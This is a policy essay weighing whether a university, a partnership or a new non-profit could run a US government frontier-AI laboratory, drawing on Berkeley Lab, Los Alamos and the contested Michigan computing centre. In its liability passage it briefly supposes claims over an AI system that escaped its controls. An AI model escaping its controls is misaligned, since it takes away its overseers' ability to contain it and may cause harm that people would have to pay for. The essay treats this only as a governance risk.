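
The Berkeley Lab contract shows what a university can offer scientists that an AI company may not. A scientist or engineer there may teach one course every two years at any University of California campus. The director can grant staff up to six months of research or teaching leave at full salary after they have worked there for four and a half years, and up to a year after nine. University faculty can hold management posts at the laboratory and receive an extra stipend of up to 30 per cent of their campus salary.

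These terms would suit researchers who wanted to stay involved in academic life, and there are probably more of them than in 2022, judging by the number of new PhDs choosing universities. But only a limited number of staff can take the leave, and the laboratory does not pay their travel costs. An AI laboratory would also find it hard to give a year's leave to someone leading the training of a new model.

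Some of the benefits depend on the university being the employer, as it is at Berkeley Lab. Employees there, for instance, keep their vacation credit when they move between the laboratory and a campus. The university no longer employs the staff at Los Alamos and Livermore, so the partners there would have to negotiate such terms one by one.

No published evidence seems to show whether AI researchers would take the same job more readily from a university than from a company. Figures on where graduates go don't separate the effect of the employer from the effects of pay, computing, freedom and location. The 2019 and 2020 surveys measured trust in institutions and attitudes to military projects, but not this preference.

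An experiment could give a better answer by asking researchers whether they would apply for a job at a government AI laboratory. Everyone would read the same job description, except that the kind of operator it named would be chosen at random for each person. Repeating the test with different salaries would show how much pay people would give up to work for a university, and that amount could be compared with the gaps of $61 million to $861 million. The most useful answers would come from American citizens with experience of training large models, because they would be the hardest for the laboratory to replace.

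## Could a university run a government laboratory for frontier AI?

Universities already manage government laboratories with budgets in the billions, so one could certainly hold the contract for a government AI laboratory. It is less clear whether a university would run the laboratory better than a company or a new non-profit, or whether it could refuse work it thought dangerous.

### What has been proposed

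In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all mental work. The commission wanted the government to be able to sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It did not specify who would run a laboratory, or whether the program would include one, since the companies could do the work in their own buildings.

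The Genesis Mission is an actual programme, but a narrower one. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The order put DOE in charge and directed it to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, so that researchers could train AI models for science and use them to test hypotheses. The programme relies on the existing national laboratories and the organisations that run them. The order didn't create a laboratory to build the most capable general-purpose models or name a new operator.

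DOE was already buying computers for this kind of work. APS News' *Trump’s higher ed compact, supercomputers at national labs, and more* (2025) reported plans for nine new supercomputers at three national laboratories, in partnership with technology companies. One of them, at Argonne, was to be the largest AI supercomputer at DOE's laboratories. The University of Chicago manages Argonne through a company it set up, so that company will be responsible for the machine, although DOE pays for it.

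Proposals for an international laboratory often take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. In 2023 Ho and colleagues suggested such a project for safety research in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The same year Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. CERN's member states govern it through a council, and it employs its own staff and has no outside operator, so a laboratory that copied it would have no management contract to offer a university.

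None of these four plans names a university as operator. A university might be chosen to run a national AI laboratory if Congress paid for one and DOE contracted out its management, as it does for the weapons laboratories. Neither American plan rules this out.

### Michigan's computing centre for Los Alamos

The closest current case is a computing centre that the University of Michigan plans to build with Los Alamos. *U-M, Los Alamos to develop AI research facility in Michigan* (University of Michigan, 2024) presented it as AI research. *U-M approves $1.25B supercomputing research center despite community pushback* (Nissen, 2026) reports that Los Alamos will be a tenant, so Michigan won't be running a laboratory. The University of California managed scientists on federal land, whereas Michigan will provide the land and the federal scientists will keep their own managers. The project therefore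 tests whether a university can host secret government computing, but not whether a university can direct it.

Steve Ceccio, who leads the project, said in an interview with the University of Michigan that Los Alamos chose Michigan after comparing what several universities and states could offer. Nobody made such a comparison in 1943. Ceccio also said that Michigan and Los Alamos had published 1,985 papers together since 1973, without Michigan managing the laboratory. The University Record, the university's news service, reported that about 60 Los Alamos scientists met some 25 professors and 40 students and postdoctoral researchers at a joint research meeting in autumn 2026. Los Alamos is thus getting to know possible recruits at a university that doesn't employ the laboratory's staff.

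The whole project will cost about $1.25 billion, but reports differ on the cost of its first stage. *‘We don't want your community benefits’* (Allnutt, 2026) reports that the university's regents approved up to $785 million in construction costs, while WEMU's *U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed with Ypsi Township research computing* (2026) put the initial phase at $450 million.

Jay Coghlan, director of the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, called the project a "sweetheart deal" for Los Alamos. He told MacGregor (2026), in *Nuclear Watch New Mexico warns Ypsi Township computing center will accelerate nuclear*, that Los Alamos would contribute $300 million and get 100 megawatts of computing, while the university would get 10. By those figures, Los Alamos would pay about 24 per cent of the cost and use about 91 per cent of the power. Coghlan opposes the project, and his figures may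 leave out rent. But Michigan Public's *U-M Regents approve "research computing center" in Ypsilanti Township* (2026) also reports that Los Alamos would use about 90 per cent of the capacity. The state of Michigan agreed to provide $100 million, and in March 2026 the county's commissioners backed a bill to withdraw the money, according to Meerschaert (2026), in *Washtenaw County Commissioners weigh in on data centers*.

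The university plans to use its share for work such as speeding up drug discovery and analysing brain tumours. It told Michigan Public that the weapons work would be limited to modelling that helps keep the existing stockpile safe and reliable (*University of Michigan chooses site for controversial "computing center" near Ypsilanti*, 2026).

The University of Michigan's public answers about secrecy are hard to reconcile with what Los Alamos National Laboratory has said. The university says in its FAQ that facilities handling "sensitive information" are at specialised federal sites, "not university-based research environments". Yet Los Alamos describes one of the project's two facilities as being for classified federal research. Patrick Fitch, a deputy director of Los Alamos, told the student newspaper that one computer there would process "secret restricted data" from the nuclear weapons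 programme, as Michigan News Source relayed. The university may have meant something narrower by "sensitive", but a resident who read only its answers could easily have concluded that the site would hold no secrets. Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the level of classification seemed to set this project apart from the many other collaborations between universities and weapons laboratories, according to Truthout's *Resistance Grows Against Michigan Data Center That Would Fuel Nuclear Weapons Research*.

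Most of the opposition has come from Ypsilanti Township, where the university wants to build. The township formally opposed the site in August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *U of M purchases 124 acres in Ypsilanti Township as potential site* (2026), and said it would prefer an industrial site near an airport. But Michigan's constitution gives public universities enough autonomy that they don't have to follow local zoning laws. In August 2026 the university chose the site the township had opposed.

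This freedom from zoning is an advantage that a public university, unlike a company, can bring to a government project. The university lost a good deal of trust by using it. The township's attorney, Doug Winters, told CBS News' *University of Michigan chooses Ypsilanti Township site for research computing and data* that the university's word "means nothing to us". He pointed out that nothing in the deed would stop the university from changing how it used the site.

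On 19 November 2026 the regents approved the project by 7 votes to 1 and set aside $5 million for community projects. Paul Brown, who voted against it, said the university could find a community that would consent. Nearly 400 people came to a town hall that evening to oppose the centre, according to WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township vows to continue fight over U-M/Los Alamos computing center* (2026). The township may challenge the university's zoning exemption on the grounds that 90 per cent of the project is for Los Alamos. It may also try to force a study of whether the land contains an Indigenous burial ground. Winters hopes that the governor-elect, Jocelyn Benson, will get a moratorium on new data centres passed. If none of this stops the project, construction should begin in late 2027, according to Braddock's *U-M regents approve supercomputing facility in Ypsilanti Township despite community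 opposition*, and the university plans to open the centre in autumn 2031.

Opposition on campus is harder to measure. Activists interrupted a lecture on AI in May 2025, according to Kiss FM Detroit's *University of Michigan to Approve Land Purchase for $1.2B Data Centers* (2025). Rohde, a historian at the university, argued in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* (2026) that the history of such partnerships since the Second World War shows "grave intellectual, institutional, and ethical challenges". Rohde wanted faculty, students, staff and residents to deliberate on the project together.

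The faculty voted on seven motions in April 2026, but none was about Los Alamos. The closest, a motion to reject a fellowship programme for military officers, passed with 77.7 per cent, according to the University of Michigan Faculty Senate's *University Senate Meeting* (2026). Only 30 per cent of those eligible voted. The result suggests that many politically active professors are wary of military ties, but it can't show how the whole faculty would vote on the computing centre.

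Many residents object to the noise, the generator emissions and the risk to a river, and they would probably object to a company's data centre for the same reasons. The university's name did little to reassure them. A laboratory on existing federal land would avoid some of these disputes, though it would still need a lot of electricity.

### What the operator would have to do

Running a frontier AI laboratory involves at least five jobs, and universities have experience with parts of each.

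| Job | What universities do now | What no university seems to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Train models on computers worth billions | Manage national laboratories with supercomputers | Train a model that leads the field at today's scale |
| Guard against foreign states | Help run laboratories that hold nuclear secrets | Protect a frontier model that other states want to steal |
| Decide what is safe | Review research proposals and grade a laboratory's science | Have the final say on whether the government may build a dangerous system |
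| Set publication rules | Publish openly and keep secret work at separate sites | Decide alone what a classified laboratory may publish |
| Deal with companies | Buy equipment, do joint research and share in laboratory companies | Run a government laboratory that competes with its own suppliers |

The size of the budget would be the least unusual part of the job. The University of California's three laboratories spend more than $10 billion a year, though the government decides how they spend most of it. But managing a laboratory that owns a supercomputer doesn't give a university experience of training frontier models, nearly all of which now come from companies.

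Michigan's centre is also small and slow to develop by industry standards. The university told CBS News that it would use a tenth of the energy of a commercial data centre. Coghlan's total of 110 megawatts would therefore imply about 1,100 megawatts for a commercial centre. Michigan's is due to open nearly seven years after the university announced it. Part of the delay came from the search for a site, so a government that already had land and power could move faster. But a laboratory that took seven years to get its first large computer would have little chance of catching up with companies already training new models.

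Security would be harder than at a weapons laboratory, because a stolen model is easier to use than a stolen warhead design. A foreign state with the design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium and factories to make the parts, while one that copies a model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training) needs only enough computers to run it.

The University of California's record gives little reason to think a university would be especially good at preventing this. Los Alamos had clearances, fences and guards, but still had security lapses that damaged the university's standing in Washington. DOE had the final word on security there and would presumably insist on the same at an AI laboratory. The operator would still have to make its staff follow the rules while letting them share code and results quickly enough to do their jobs.

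Decisions about safety would probably come up more often too. In the 1980s a warhead went through formal phases that could take years. An AI laboratory might have to decide several times a year whether to continue training a model, what to test it for and who could use it. Quarterly board meetings would be too infrequent for many of these decisions, so the operator would need people inside the laboratory with authority to stop work.

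The University of California never claimed the authority to block weapons projects. MIT's Sheehan committee did delay one missile project, but the Navy gave the laboratory the work once MIT had decided to give up the laboratory. A university that wanted its safety reviews to last would need the government to agree to them in the contract, before the first dispute.

Publishing research is the job universities know best, but at a classified laboratory the government would set the most important rules for it. The university could still press to publish methods and safety results while keeping the models secret. It could also give outside scientists a way to appeal when officials withheld a result.

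An AI laboratory's dealings with companies would raise conflicts of interest that the weapons laboratories rarely faced. The laboratory would need chips and data centres, and perhaps models, from firms that might also be its competitors. The university's professors might consult for those firms or own shares in them. University rules on such conflicts are designed mainly for individual researchers, but the university itself might depend on a company for research money.

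### What puts good operators off

The government might also have trouble persuading a good university to take the contract. In 2004 the National Research Council considered why qualified organisations might not bid to run Los Alamos and Livermore. It thought their main reasons for bidding were national service, prestige and access to talented people and technology, and probably not the fee. It also listed deterrents, most of which would apply to an AI laboratory.

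The Council's first concern was liability. It wrote that qualified contractors "simply will not put their entire assets and/or reputation at risk" for a small fee and some prestige. It wanted the government to clarify, and if possible expand, its promise to cover the consequences of a laboratory's work when the operator had done nothing wrong, and it thought operators shouldn't have to accept a lower fee in return.

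Liability would be a larger problem for AI than for nuclear work. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government covers DOE's contractors for nuclear accidents. That law wasn't written for the claims an AI laboratory might face, such as those over a cyberattack or a system that escaped its controls. In 1992 the University of California planned a $15 million reserve against accidents at its laboratories. That would cover very little of a claim for billions, and a university also has hospitals, student fees and an endowment to protect. A responsible board should not sign a contract without a clear federal promise to pay such claims.

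The next deterrent was detailed direction by the government. The Council wanted DOE to specify results and let the operator decide how to achieve them, using its own business methods where the law allowed. It thought the operator should shield scientists from officials who wanted to micromanage them. This would be harder with AI than with most research, because officials may have strong views about which uses of a model to allow, and may want to change the permitted uses quickly. But an operator that kept officials out of everything would also keep them out of safety decisions, where the public has good reason to want some government control. The contract would have to distinguish government interference in purchasing or hiring from legitimate government decisions about danger.

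The Council also worried about short contracts. Preparing a bid takes a lot of work, and an organisation that might lose the laboratory after five years has less reason to invest in it. The Council noted that Britain had moved to a 25-year contract for its nuclear weapons laboratories in 2003, and that NASA could lengthen or shorten the California Institute of Technology's contract for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory according to performance. NASA's arrangement seems better suited to AI, because nobody can know what an AI laboratory will need to do in 25 years.

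The Council wrote that one of the greatest deterrents was the risk of nasty surprises after the award, such as old pollution, decaying buildings or personnel disputes. A new AI laboratory would have none of these problems, unless the government created it by taking over a company's staff and models.

### A university, a partnership or a new non-profit?

The government could give the contract to a university alone, as it did with Los Alamos until 2006. It could hire a company that a university owns with industrial partners, as it does now at Livermore. Triad, which runs Los Alamos, is a non-profit version of this arrangement. The government could also set up an independent non-profit with academics among its trustees.

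In 1979, DOE's own advisers favoured something like the non-profit if the University of California ever gave up the laboratories. The University of California Academic Senate's 1989 report quotes their advice to consider it "first and foremost, but not exclusively". They wanted a board of "accomplished citizens" from many backgrounds who knew the laboratories and appreciated their mission. They didn't ask for academics in particular. People chosen for appreciating the mission might not be the most willing to question it.

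Two members of the 1989 faculty committee suggested something close to this, a separate corporation, but it would have stayed within the university's legal structure and left the university with some responsibility for the laboratories. The committee also mentioned Associated Universities Incorporated, a non-profit consortium of universities that then ran Brookhaven National Laboratory.

| | University alone | Company with industrial partners | Independent non-profit |
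|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Campus ties and university benefits | Some campus ties, plus industrial engineers | Free to design its own jobs, but has no campus |
| Openness | Public records and meetings, if the university is public | Private board | Depends on its charter |
| Security | Would have to build up expertise | Partners can supply expertise | Would have to hire expertise |
| Legitimacy | The university's reputation | Mixed with the partners' reputations | The trustees' reputations |
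| Speed | Exists already, but consults widely | Can start quickly if the partners agree | Has to be set up first |
| Power to refuse | Has other income, but needs the right in its contract | Needs its partners' consent | Can put the right in its charter, but may have no other income |

Management by a university alone would be the simplest arrangement for researchers who want to teach or move between the laboratory and a campus, as staff at Lawrence Berkeley can. It would also expose a public university to records requests and angry meetings, which are a nuisance for managers but were among the few ways outsiders learned about Livermore. This design is weakest on security and large construction projects, because those are not what universities do best. It could also be slow if faculty objected. When Lawrence wanted Livermore in 1952, the Regents agreed within months, but the faculty had not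 yet begun to object.

A partnership would bring in people with experience of building data centres and guarding secrets. The National Research Council thought partnerships gave an operator a wider range of skills but could leave gaps in communication between the members. It advised the government to check that a partnership had a workable way to use each member's strengths. For AI, the choice of partner would matter more than the legal form. A construction firm would add useful skills but no experience of training models. An AI company would have that experience, but it would learn what the government was building while selling products that competed with it.

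The partnership could also help to pay staff more than the government reimburses, though current sums are small. For 2026–27 the UC Regents set aside an estimated $3.6 million for the university's share of staff costs at Los Alamos and Livermore that the government doesn't cover. Up to $600,000 was for a fellowship and a childcare centre. If companies paid AI researchers $1 million a year each, the remaining $3 million would cover the $305,000 gap between that and what the government reimburses for about ten researchers. Commercial partners would have to contribute far more to make a difference, and they would want something in return.

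An independent non-profit would have the clearest purpose. Its trustees would oversee only one institution, whereas the University of California's president in the late 1980s had about two weeks a year for two weapons laboratories. The trustees could all get security clearances, which took about twelve months when the faculty committee began its work in 1986, and could then see everything they were responsible for. A university's governing board is too large and changes too often for all its members to be cleared easily.

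A new non-profit would start without a reputation, so its standing would depend heavily on who its trustees were and how they were chosen. Outsiders would have little reason to regard the trustees as independent if the government appointed them all, and trustees who chose their own successors could become a closed group. It might be better for several universities and scientific societies to each appoint some of the trustees for fixed terms, with the government able to reject a candidate only on security grounds.

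A non-profit operator's main weakness would be money. A university that gives up a laboratory still has income from students, hospitals and other grants, but a non-profit with one federal contract would probably have to close if it refused its only customer. Its trustees could therefore have a clear right to refuse dangerous work and still hesitate to use it. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the non-profit an endowment, or by guaranteeing staff their pay for a year or two after a refusal. Non-profit status would not protect the operator from being replaced, either. Associated Universities was a non-profit consortium, and by 2003 it no longer ran Brookhaven.

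None of the three designs would give the operator much independence under the contracts the University of California signed. On paper, the university had the most freedom to refuse, because it could give notice and survive financially. But it never left, and its last contracts as sole operator no longer let it withdraw early. A right to refuse individual projects would be more useful than a right to leave, because leaving is so drastic that operators will rarely threaten it or be believed if they do.

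On balance, a non-profit with secure funding looks better for a laboratory whose main purpose is safety, because independence matters most there. A partnership looks better for a laboratory that has to build and guard frontier models in competition with companies. A university on its own could manage a smaller, mostly open laboratory, but it would be a risky choice for either of the other two kinds.

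### What AI changes

The best argument for giving a university a larger role is that AI is much more useful to a university than warheads were. WEMU's *U-M president defends Los Alamos computing center* (2026) reports that Domenico Grasso, Michigan's president, defended the Los Alamos centre partly by saying that the university's medical school wants to lead the nation in using AI. A government AI laboratory could give professors access to computers and models that only companies can now afford. It could also publish safety research that a company might withhold for commercial reasons, and it would have no shareholders pressing it to release a model early.

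Some scientists might also prefer a university to the alternatives. When Los Alamos turned 80, its director, Thom Mason, told the UC Regents that the military had been due to take over the contract after the research phase, but that many scientists wanted to stay with a research university. The Academic Senate gives a different explanation, crediting Lawrence and his accelerator. Both could be true, though Mason was speaking decades later to the board of a university that helps run his laboratory. If he is right, the university's name did matter to staff when the alternative was the military. AI researchers in 2019 also had little trust in the American military, so a university might help if the government would otherwise run the laboratory through the Pentagon.

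However, AI researchers can work for private companies, an option postwar bomb designers didn't have. The best case against a university starts from this difference. In 1943 many of the people who understood nuclear physics were professors, and no company had designed an atomic bomb. The people with the most experience of training frontier models now work for companies, so a government that chose its operator only for technical ability would probably start with those companies. A university would need to offer something else, such as independence from the market. The University of California's record is not encouraging, because it had plenty of independence in theory but rarely used it to question what its laboratories built.

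Civilian uses also make secrecy harder. Los Alamos can put its weapons codes on one computer in Michigan and leave the university's cancer research on another. A general-purpose model can't always be divided this way, because the model that helps a biologist design a drug may also help someone design a toxin. The laboratory could classify the whole model, but it would then lose most of the civilian benefits that made a university want to take part. If it gave campuses access instead, it would have to control what thousands of people asked the model to do, and the university would be responsible for any weakness in those controls.

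Private rivals would also limit what a refusal could achieve. In the United States only the government could order a warhead, so stopping work at both weapons laboratories would have stopped American warhead design. If a university halted training at a government AI laboratory because a model seemed dangerous, a company could keep building a similar one. The refusal would have more effect if the laboratory could publish its reasons, because regulators could then ask companies to meet the same standard. If the reasons were classified, the companies might never learn what the laboratory found.
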